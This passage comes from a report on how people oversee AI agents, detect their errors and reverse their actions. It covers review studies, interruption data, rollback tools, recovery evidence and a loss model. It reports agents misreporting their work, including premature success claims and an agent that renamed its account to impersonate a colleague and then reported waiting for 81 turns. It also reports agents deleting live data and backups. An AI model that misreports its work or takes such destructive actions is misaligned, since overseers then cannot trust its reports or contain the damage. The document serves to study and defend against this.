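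Real reviewers could do better or worse than these participants. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective, which gave the participants far more reason for suspicion than most workplaces would. But the participants also had little to lose, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

### Clearer displays and the same missed errors

If people check the wrong things, a clearer account of the agent's work might direct them to the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser.

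Participants in the first study used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps beside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

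The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent's plan was sensible without showing that it made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

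In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the step-by-step display and compared it with the ordinary version, balancing the tasks between them. The share of correct judgments rose from 73% (35 of 48) to 77% (37 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

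With the new display, participants took 230 seconds on average when they caught an error, instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A study of 12 people can't rule out an improvement in accuracy, but the result gives no reason to expect one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks on the checklist may have made people too confident. The ticks followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a tick beside it. A shop that builds a similar screen can expect faster reviews, but it should measure whether staff catch more errors before relying on the screen.

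### How developers check agents at work

To find out what people do outside experiments, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They describe four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control:** setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
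- **Co-planning:** working out a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.
- **Post hoc review:** examining and correcting the finished work.

The developers put considerable effort into prevention, through a priori control and co-planning, but rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed it. Indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, often alerted them to problems. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

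Developers therefore have to notice most errors when they review the work afterward, and in that review they took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent.

These shortcuts save a lot of time and catch many visible failures, but they are poor at catching silent ones. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the available checks, and in the browser studies a reasonable-looking process misled people. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to spot a mistake.

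Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code behaved. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which is reasonable if nothing depends on them. The interviews show that the shortcuts exist but can't establish how common they are, especially because 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers.

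### What interruptions and objections reveal

Data from real use cover many more people. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which also supplied the share of irreversible tool calls, draws on millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.)

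People seem to move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, which fits this pattern. At the time, Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings as they got to know the product.

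Users may interrupt an agent without having caught an error. They may have remembered a missing detail, changed their minds or lost patience with a slow command. The agent may have been right, or the interruption may have come after a harmful change took effect. People who approve each step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse a prompt instead, so some of the extra interruptions by people who don't approve each step may replace refusals.

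The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Suppose a user interrupts nine turns in 100, and four of those interruptions stop a real error. The interruption rate is 9% whether the agent made five errors, of which the user caught 80%, or 40 errors, of which the user caught 10%.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. It also cites earlier research in which users interrupted agents in 5% of interactions but pushed back against the output in 41% of turns. Users thus seem to object mostly after the agent has produced something, though many objections may concern taste or a change of plan rather than errors.

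About 90% of the episodes led to lost effort and trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. Only 9% of episodes showed a resolution in the session, and in 91% of those the developer had to ask explicitly for the correction. This suggests that agents seldom correct errors unprompted, but the method favours that result because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer objected. Their data leave out errors that the agent fixed by itself, errors that the developer corrected by hand without objecting, and errors that nobody noticed, so they can't provide a detection rate.

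Reviewers may also have more to check in future. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If total review time stays the same, reviewers will have a fifth less time for each change.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Tang and colleagues collected episodes that developers objected to. In 23% of them, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. This share grew over the period they studied, even though the episodes became less common overall. Because it leaves out cases where developers didn't object, it doesn't show how often agents' reports are wrong in general.

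An agent can accurately report what it has concluded and still mislead the reader. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only those reports would have blamed a slow colleague. An alert about the renamed account would have revealed the problem.

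An agent's actions and its reports depend on the same information. If the shop's agent confuses two customers called Maria Silva, it will refund the wrong one and report that Maria Silva has her refund. Asking the agent to confirm the refund will probably produce the same answer. The payment service independently records which account received the money, so checking that record can reveal the mistake.

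Agents also tend not to act on evidence against their own conclusions. Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on as before. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error.

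These results favour having a separate program review the action logs. The researchers judged that an independent reviewer could have caught 74% of the errors, but they didn't test one. A language model labelled the runs, and no person checked its labels. The analysis also covers only failed runs. If successful runs contain as many contradictory remarks, an automatic reviewer would raise many false alarms.

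An agent's report is still useful, because an admission of error comes quickly and takes little effort to get. The agent that wiped a web project's database in July 2026 told the developer within minutes. Staff should act on an admission immediately, but check a report of success against another system's records.

### Comparing the ways an error can come to light

The table compares five other channels. The delays are rough estimates based on how each channel works, since the studies above didn't measure them.

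| Channel | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test | Errors that someone thought to test for | Everything else | Seconds or minutes |
| Alert on unusual access | New permissions, unusual volumes of data | Wrong actions that look ordinary | Minutes, if someone responds |
| Automatic review of action logs | Conflicts between the request, the data and the action | Anything the log leaves out | Minutes to a day |
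| Customers | Missing orders, excessive charges | Errors they can't see or that benefit them | Hours to weeks |
| Injured party outside the company | Damage to their own systems or money | Harm they don't know about or can't trace | Days to months |

An alert on unusual access could have revealed Meta's data exposure, which no ordinary test would have caught. Alerts are much less useful for catching a wrong $20 refund, because it looks like a correct one.

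Customer complaints give a distorted picture of an agent's errors. Someone who receives too small a refund will complain, but someone who receives two refunds may well say nothing, so if the shop relied on complaints, it would conclude that its agent only ever underpays. If the agent emails one customer's address and order history to another, only the recipient can report it, because the person harmed has no way of knowing.

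Someone harmed by an agent's error may notice it before the company that runs the agent does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But they usually can't switch the agent off and may not know whose it is. The shop should therefore name a contact for reports in every message its agent sends, and make sure the reports reach someone who can stop the agent.

Adding a detection channel helps most when it catches errors that the existing ones miss. A log reviewer that uses the same model as the agent and reads the agent's explanations may repeat its mistakes. Comparing the day's refunds with the bank statement and with customers' requests is simpler but more independent. It also reveals some silent errors, because a mismatch shows up without anyone having to suspect a problem. When staff find a silent error by chance, they can add a check that alerts them to the next one of that kind.

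### How long it takes to find an error by sampling

Staff can't inspect every action, so a shop may have them check a random sample. If they inspect a share *s* of all actions and catch a share *c* of the errors they inspect, each error has a chance of *s* × *c* of being caught. The average number of errors up to and including the first one caught is then

1 / (*s* × *c*)

If reviewers inspect 10% of actions and catch half the errors they inspect, the agent makes an average of 1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 errors by the time they catch one. At ten errors a month, they take two months on average to catch the first, and by then they have missed 19 others.

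It can easily take longer. The chance that *n* errors in a row all escape is (1 − *s* × *c*)ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 errors. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the shop has to wait for 59 errors, or about six months. Sampling helps even less in rescuing a particular customer. If the agent wrongly deletes an account, a reviewer has a 5% chance of catching that deletion, however long the grace period lasts.

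| Change to the review | Errors up to the first catch | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Two months |
| Inspect 20% of actions instead of 10% | 10 | One month |
| Catch every error inspected | 10 | One month |
| Inspect the riskiest 10%, if it contains half the errors | 4 | 12 days |

Choosing which actions to inspect is the easiest way to improve detection, because it adds no work. The shop could examine every deletion and large refund but only a few draft replies. It should still inspect some actions it considers low-risk at random, in case it has misjudged them.

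The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every error they inspect, but the programming experiment contradicts this. Suppose the shop's agent makes two equally common kinds of error, and reviewers always recognise refunds of the wrong amount but never refunds to the wrong customer. They catch half the errors they inspect, as in the example, but refunds to the wrong customer will continue indefinitely, even if staff inspect every action. The shop can discover such a gap by planting known errors of each kind among dummy orders and counting how many of each its reviewers find.

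## Reversing what the agent did

Once someone has noticed an error and stopped the agent, the shop has to repair the damage. How much it can repair depends on the method it uses and on how many changes other people have made in the meantime.

Suppose the shop's software copies the whole order database at 14:00. At 14:10 the agent, which is supposed to clear out test data, deletes 40 real orders. The software automatically emails the 40 customers to say the shop has cancelled their orders. Nobody notices until 16:10. Customers and staff make 60 legitimate changes an hour, such as placing new orders and correcting addresses, so they make ten changes between the copy and the deletion, and 120 between the deletion and its discovery.

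Before trying any repair, staff should revoke the agent's access and save a copy of the database as it stands at 16:10. If the repair goes wrong, they will have lost time but no data.

### Restoring a snapshot or replaying the log

A snapshot is a complete copy of the data at one moment. If staff replace the live database with the 14:00 snapshot, the 40 orders come back and all 130 legitimate changes disappear. This method's main advantage is that it works even if nobody can tell what the agent changed.

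Log replay is more precise. Many databases write each change to a log, in order and with the time. Staff can use it as follows:

1. They load the 14:00 snapshot onto a separate server.
2. The database repeats the logged changes from 14:00 onwards.
3. It stops just before the deletion at 14:10.

This recovers the 40 orders and the ten changes made before the deletion, but not the 120 made after it. If people make *r* legitimate changes an hour, the losses are

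snapshot: *r* × (time from the snapshot to discovery)

log replay: *r* × (time from the error to discovery)

In this case log replay saves only ten changes, because the snapshot was recent. If the last snapshot were from 02:00, replay would save 730 changes, assuming the same rate of changes. But it would still lose the 120 changes made before anyone noticed the error, so both methods lose more changes when detection is slow.

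Staff could try to skip the deletion and replay the 120 later changes. This is risky because some of those changes may depend on the deletion. If the stock system released the goods from the 40 orders and other customers bought them at 15:00, the replayed database would list the same goods as sold to two customers.

### Merging the lost data into the current version

A three-way merge compares the data just before the agent's change, just after it, and now. The difference between the first two versions is what the agent did, and the difference between the last two is what everyone else has done since. The merge reverses the agent's part and keeps the rest. If the agent and a person changed the same item, the software can't determine which version is right and should leave the decision to someone who knows.

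At the shop, log replay supplies the "before" version. Staff copy the 40 missing orders from it into the live database, and all 130 legitimate changes stay. But suppose six customers reordered after getting the cancellation email. Their new orders have new numbers, so the merge finds no conflict, and the shop sends those customers everything twice. Someone who understands the business has to look for such problems.

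Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery methods in *Can You Undo It?*, which also proposed the reversibility classes. An agent edited a text file, and in some scenarios a colleague then edited it too. The table shows how three methods handled these scenarios. Each result was the same for all four test files.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Three-way merge |
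|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to repair | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to repair | Leaves the file for a person to repair |

Restoring the whole file brought back exactly the original text, so a test that only compared the file with its earlier state would pass even though work had been lost. The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to its starting state but destroyed the row.

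An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In one test with Git, the version-control system, a colleague made a commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent had made its own. The command to go back one step removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this error. In a separate test, the undo command restored the files but lost Git's record of a merge still in progress.

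A database's rollback command only reverses changes that haven't been committed. In the SQLite tests, the agent's update had already been committed by the time the tool returned, so rollback couldn't undo it. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value before the update and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. This check kept them from overwriting changes made after the agent's. A shop could use the same check when restoring prices or addresses.

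Recovery can depend on which program a person uses. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor.

All these tests used small files and databases created for testing, and every later edit was complete before recovery began. They show specific ways an undo can go wrong, but not how often it does or what happens if people keep working during recovery.

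### Compensating in reverse order

None of these methods can recall the 40 emails. The shop has to take new actions to offset effects outside the database. Kang and colleagues trace this approach in agent systems to the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. In this pattern, every step of a long process has a matching action that offsets it. If the process fails partway, the software runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

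The software should undo the agent's steps from last to first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent creates an order, charges the customer's card and books a courier. The software should cancel the courier, then refund the card, then cancel the order. If it cancelled the order first, the courier might still collect the parcel, and the software might have no order to link the refund to.

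SagaLLM, a multi-agent planning system, works out the offsetting actions when it builds the plan. STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out. It works in limited batches and measures how severe the fault is. If a batch would leave the service worse off, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack, newest first.

The designers of STRATUS report that it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the undo agent contributed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rolling back agents' actions as one of several useful practices, but notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

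Compensation can fail too, for example if a courier has already left or a bank rejects a refund. Someone also has to write an offsetting action for each tool and keep it working when the tool changes. At the shop, compensation would mean creating the 40 orders again and sending each customer a correction. This would keep the other changes, but a customer who has already bought the same item elsewhere may not want the order back.

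| Method | 40 deleted orders | 10 changes before the deletion | 120 changes after it | 40 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot | Back | Lost | Lost | No effect |
| Replay the log to just before 14:10 | Back | Kept | Lost | No effect |
| Three-way merge | Back, possibly with duplicates | Kept | Kept, but a person must settle conflicts | No effect |
| Compensation | Created again, perhaps with new numbers | Kept | Kept | Corrected by a second email |

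The best repair here combines them. Staff replay the log on a separate server, merge the 40 orders into the live database, check for duplicates, and then write to the customers.

### Holding effects back until a check passes

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Some researchers have applied this idea to everything an agent does during a task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe software that works in these steps:

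1. The agent's changes to files go into a "shadow" copy. The agent sees its own changes there, but nobody else does.
2. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox.
3. The software records which information each change or message came from.
4. Before anything takes effect, it checks all the changes and messages together against the rules.
5. If they pass, the changes go live and the messages go out. If they don't, the software discards both.

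This is prevention, because the check comes before the effect. But it uses the mechanisms of rollback, and it makes an error very easy to reverse if the check catches it.

One of the test cases resembles the shop's. A clean-up command deletes many files in a folder that the agent may use, so each deletion is allowed on its own. Cordon counted more waiting deletions than its limit and cancelled them all. If the shop had allowed ten deletions per task, a tool like this would have kept all 40 orders and sent no emails. If the limit had been 50, the deletions would have gone ahead, and staff would have needed the repairs described above.

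Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks with a harmful outcome, such as a password ending up in a message. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed five too late and missed the other 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed Cordon and built the tasks around the kind of harm it checks for, which arises from several steps together. The perfect score shows that the mechanism works as intended on such cases, but is little evidence of how it would handle mistakes that break no written rule.

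The rollback test is more informative because it compares Cordon with tools that developers already use. Each of 15 trials ran a bad step, reversed it, and checked whether work could continue. Cordon reversed the step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and passed all 15 checks. Git's restore and reset commands took 11 to 12 milliseconds, but passed none and left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding Git's clean-up command raised the passes to 12, but Git still failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

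A shadow copy works for files but is harder to use with outside services, because a hotel can't confirm a room without reserving it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats actions differently according to their effects. When an agent books a trip, Atomix lets the hotel, flight and car reservations go ahead immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the reservations already made, in reverse order, and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email once no earlier task can still change the same booking.

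Atomix's designers compared it with other methods in two tests. In the first, an agent did 30 simulated retail tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, far higher than in normal use. A task succeeded only if it left no duplicates or half-finished changes. In the second, a process that should have stopped tried to send 500 emails.

| Method | Clean successes under heavy faults | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
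|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat | 53% | 200 |
| Compensation alone | At most 7% | 400 |
| No protection | At most 7% | 500 |

All the methods delivered another 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get to zero unwanted emails by blocking everything. The difference between 57% and 53% is a single task, so the results don't show that Atomix is better than checkpoints at finishing the work. Its advantage is in preventing unwanted emails. A checkpoint saves the agent's progress so that it can resume from there, but restoring an agent's memory without a record of its external effects can make it repeat them.

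Two other methods also let no unwanted emails through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 emails went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that if a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first can succeed and the second can fail, and Atomix can then only report the half-finished result.

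Letting the agent keep some of what it learned before a rollback can help. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, restore the agent's surroundings and its working context to the same earlier point, but save a separate summary of why the attempt failed. The summary records facts from the abandoned attempt as history that the agent may need to check again. Across three sets of long tasks, this raised the average success rate by 6.57 percentage points for the model that gained the most. The success rate measures how often agents finish tasks, not how well people can repair real damage.

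### What happened when people relied on recovery tools

All these results come from tests by the systems' own designers. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looks for public evidence of what happens in real use. It covers 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses (the software around a model that gives it tasks and carries out its tool calls), 12 platforms for long-running agents, and 12 research systems. For each system, it looks for evidence on eight recovery mechanisms. It uses "recovery" broadly, so these include preventive controls such as human approval.

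It found 128 reports in which an identifiable person or organisation used one of these mechanisms in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
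| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation of external effects | 0 | – |

The individual reports show that an undo can reverse too much or too little. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran the undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own changes, which they had not yet saved to the project's history. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started. Some users could resume a session only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, and others got the session back without its settings.

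Logs have the best record, with no outright failures in 25 reports. People used them to find out what had happened and repair it, though a log doesn't restore anything by itself.

No harness offered compensation of external effects. Two of the 38 harnesses and platforms had a similar feature, but it only cleaned up the software's own records when a later step failed. Three of the 12 research systems had tested compensation, and Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real work. A shop that wants its software to correct wrong emails or refunds will therefore probably have to build that feature itself.

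### Why 19 out of 128 is not a success rate

The study can't support the conclusion that recovery works only 15% of the time, because for 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from the user is an issue on GitHub, where people mostly write when something has gone wrong. Suppose users roll back 10,000 times and 9,900 attempts work. If one in ten failures leads to a public report but only one in 9,900 successes does, there will be public reports of ten failures and one success.

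The study's counting method adds to the problem because it records at most one result for each mechanism in each system. A harness whose users have successfully undone thousands of edits therefore counts no more than one with a single failed attempt.

Classifying the outcomes also involved judgement. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each did one pass of the initial coding. In 35 cases, both passes recorded that someone had used a mechanism in real work but gave different outcomes. Language models also resolved the disagreements between passes. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against its evidence, but no second person did so independently.

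The study is much better evidence of what can fail than of how often it fails. A designer can use its cases as a list of tests, such as whether an undo also removes a person's own work or misses changes made by a helper agent. The study also found that harness projects seldom publish measurements of their recovery, so a buyer usually can't look up a better estimate of how often it fails.

Academic research has paid little attention to reversing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory, permissions and other information between tasks. Only 27, or 6%, offer any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include works on correcting the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues write that the last is rarer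 still.

In Hapuarachchi's study, 34 of the 38 harnesses and platforms at least document some form of rollback. The survey's 6% is a share of research works, many of which had no reason to include an undo function. Together, the two studies suggest that rollback features are common in products but that researchers have rarely examined them.

### What makes a reversal dependable

The choice of method matters little if the agent has deleted the snapshots or nobody is allowed to restore them. Four arrangements make a reversal much more likely to work.

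**The agent's credentials shouldn't give access to the backups.** At PocketOS, a single request from the agent deleted both the live data and the backups. The shop should keep its snapshots in a separate account that no password or token on the agent's machine can open. The database log needs the same protection, because replay stops at the first gap. The shop should keep both for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed.

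**Reversing an agent's actions requires a complete log of them.** For each call, the log should contain the time, the exact request, the value before the change, and any reference number from an outside service. Without the list of 40 recipients, for example, the shop can't send its corrections. The tools should write the log rather than the agent, whose own account may be wrong, as it was at Replit. The agent also needs its own login. If it shares one with an employee, nobody can reliably separate its changes from that person's, which a merge requires.

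The shop should decide in advance who has the authority to restore a snapshot, who takes over when that person is away, and whom to call at the hosting company. Restoring the 14:00 snapshot would bring back 40 orders but undo 130 later changes. That may be the right choice if the orders are urgent and the changes are trivial, but it is a business decision that a technician may hesitate to make alone. At PocketOS, reaching the right person took far longer than the repair.

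**Timed restore drills.** A backup can exist and still be unusable, as the producers of the Swedish reality show found when the copy of their edited season failed. The only way to find out beforehand is to restore something. The shop could run a drill like this:

1. Make a full-size copy of the order database, with its emails switched off, and delete some orders from it.
2. Let a colleague keep making changes to the copy for two hours.
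3. Alert the person on duty without saying what is missing.
4. Record when that person starts work, when the orders are back, and when normal service could resume.
5. Check that the deleted orders have returned and that the colleague's later changes are still there.

Staff should time the drill from the alert, because timing it from the restore command would have missed nearly all of PocketOS's delay. The drill should use a full-size copy of the data, since loading a snapshot and replaying a log both take longer with more data. Staff should also use the log to find out which customers need a message, and draft those messages.

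The first few drills are the most valuable, since they usually reveal problems such as a missing permission or an incomplete backup. Drills are much less likely to reveal rare failures. If 22% of restores fail, twelve drills in a row will still all succeed about 5% of the time, so a year of faultless monthly drills can't rule out a failure rate of about one in five at the usual 95% confidence level. Varying the drills helps more than repeating the same one. Staff could delete a few rows one month and a whole database the next, or hold a drill on a Friday evening when the person who normally restores the data is away.

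## Dividing effort between prevention and containment

The shop's staff can spend a day rehearsing restores or tightening the agent's permissions. The better use of that day depends on how much damage a typical error does, and especially on how much of that damage happens before anyone can react.

### Estimating the expected loss

Suppose the agent attempts *n* actions, and a share *e* of them would cause harm if they took effect. If the preventive controls miss a share *m* of those, then

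expected loss = *n* × *e* × *m* × [*I* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *T* + *C*]

Multiplying *n*, *e* and *m* gives the number of harmful actions that get through. The bracket is the average loss from each of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Actions the agent attempts | 10,000 |
| *e* | Share of actions that would cause harm | 0.1% |
| *m* | Miss rate of the preventive controls | 11% |
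| *I* | Irreversible loss that occurs immediately | $0 or $50,000 |
| *r* | Further loss per hour until someone stops the error | $1,000 |
| *T* | Exposure window | 2 hours |
| *q* | Share of the hourly loss that a reversal restores | 50% |
| *C* | Cost of recovery, including disruption until normal service returns | $500 |

All these values are invented except *m*, which is the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed in August 2026. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to recognise than planted commands, so the real miss rate could well be higher.

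With these values, 1.1 harmful actions get through on average.

| Change | Expected loss if *I* = $0 | Expected loss if *I* = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,650 | $56,650 |
| Halve the exposure window *T* | $1,100 | $56,100 |
| Halve the miss rate *m* | $825 | $28,325 |

Halving *m* always halves the loss, because *m* multiplies everything in the bracket. Halving *T* only affects the part of the loss that grows with time, so the share it saves is

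(1 − *q*) × *r* × *T* ÷ (2 × [*I* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *T* + *C*])

That is a third of the loss when nothing is irreversible, but only about 1% when each error immediately destroys $50,000.

Halving *m* therefore never saves less than halving *T*, but it may cost much more. Suppose that, for every 10,000 actions, alerts that halve *T* cost $200 and a classifier that halves *m* costs $600. If *I* is zero, the alerts alone save the shop $350 after costs, and the classifier alone saves $225. Buying both saves $300, less than the alerts alone, because each reduces the amount the other can save. If *I* is $50,000, the classifier alone saves $27,725 after costs, while the alerts alone still save $350.

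Reducing *I* can achieve more than either. Capping the irreversible loss at $5,000 per error cuts the expected loss from $56,650 to $7,150, even if the controls miss just as many errors and staff take just as long to notice them.

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but in practice *q* tends to fall as *T* grows, because people keep working with the wrong data and make the error harder to reverse. So faster detection is worth somewhat more than the table shows.

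### What a stricter control costs

The cost of false blocks has to be added separately, because it comes from harmless actions. If a control stops a share *f* of them and each false block costs *b*, then

cost of false blocks = *n* × (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

Two realistic settings for Anthropic's classifier are the fast filter alone, which misses 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks 8.5% of calls, and both stages together, which miss 17% and wrongly block 0.4%. The totals below assume that each false block costs the shop $5 in delay and staff time.

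| Setting | Loss plus false blocks if *I* = $0 | Loss plus false blocks if *I* = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (fast filter alone) | $5,236 | $38,236 |
| Lenient (both stages) | $2,750 | $87,750 |

For reversible errors, the strict setting costs nearly twice as much as the lenient one because it mostly produces interruptions. For errors with a large irreversible loss, the strict setting costs less than half as much. The two settings break even when *I* is about $2,400, though that figure is very rough because the miss rates come from only 52 actions. Even so, the shop clearly shouldn't use one setting for everything its agent does. It could apply the strict setting to deletions and the lenient one to draft replies.

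### Repair time and time between failures

Economists have studied this choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished between reducing the probability of a loss, which they called self-protection, and reducing its size, which they called self-insurance. In the loss formula, self-protection lowers *m* and self-insurance lowers the amount in the bracket. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, uses "prevention" for both.

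Web engineers later had their own version of the debate. Allspaw (2010), in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, argued that for most types of failure, recovering quickly matters more than failing less often. (MTTR is the mean time to repair, and MTBF is the mean time between failures.) He compared a Jeep with a Rolls-Royce. The Jeep's designers expected owners to break it, so they made it easy to repair, while a Rolls-Royce can go back to the manufacturer for a long and expensive repair.

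If a website runs for *B* hours between a repair and the next failure, and each repair takes *R* hours, it is down for a share *R* ÷ (*B* + *R*) of the time. Halving *R* or doubling *B* reduces this share to *R* ÷ (2*B* + *R*). If downtime is the only harm, the two changes are equally good, and it makes sense to choose whichever takes less effort. Allspaw pointed to methods that can make repair easy, such as releasing a change to a small percentage of users or putting a new feature behind a switch.

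The same is true of the loss formula when *I* and *C* are both zero. Allspaw made an exception for failures such as accidental data loss, which he thought should never happen. His rule therefore supports containing reversible errors, but it doesn't justify letting an agent delete records freely.

In 2017 Allspaw added a correction rejecting any averaging of repair times, because incidents aren't comparable and people can always argue about when one began. This goes a bit too far here, since an expected loss is an average by definition. But his objection is a good reason to estimate *T* separately for each kind of error, because a single figure combining wrong refunds with deleted databases would describe neither.

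An average can also hide how long affected customers wait. Brooker (2026) simulated outages from both sides, using the duration that the server records and the remaining wait of each client that arrives during an outage. If clients arrive at a steady rate, their average wait is

E[*T*²] / (2 × E[*T*])

If 99 errors last one minute each and one lasts 30 hours, the average error lasts 19 minutes, but the average customer who encounters an error waits about 14 hours for a fix. If customers leave for good after a day, the loss isn't proportional to an error's length, and a shop that puts 19 minutes into the formula will underestimate the loss. Shortening the rare long error would then reduce the loss far more than shortening the one-minute errors.

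### Errors that nobody foresaw

The best argument for containment is that a backup can help whatever went wrong, while a blocking rule works only if someone imagined the error, or at least the kind of error, in advance. This argument has a longer history in the study of public risks. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, contrast anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, with resilience, which relies on learning from harm and recovering. Anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky think this knowledge is often impossible to obtain. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, organisation and communication, which people can use to solve problems they didn't expect.

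At the shop, those resources would be complete logs, tested backups, money for refunds and staff who know how the data fits together. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that resilience is usually the better strategy, but accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, which an organisation may not survive to learn from.

Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds risk and resilience approaches comparably suitable for unknown threats, since people rarely know nothing about a threat and can use what they do know in both. This fits AI agents quite well. Nobody could have predicted that the agent at PocketOS would respond to a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, but anyone who inspected the agent's token could have seen that it allowed the deletion. Narrow permissions limit what an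 agent can do whatever its reasons, so they prevent errors with much less foresight than a blocking rule needs.

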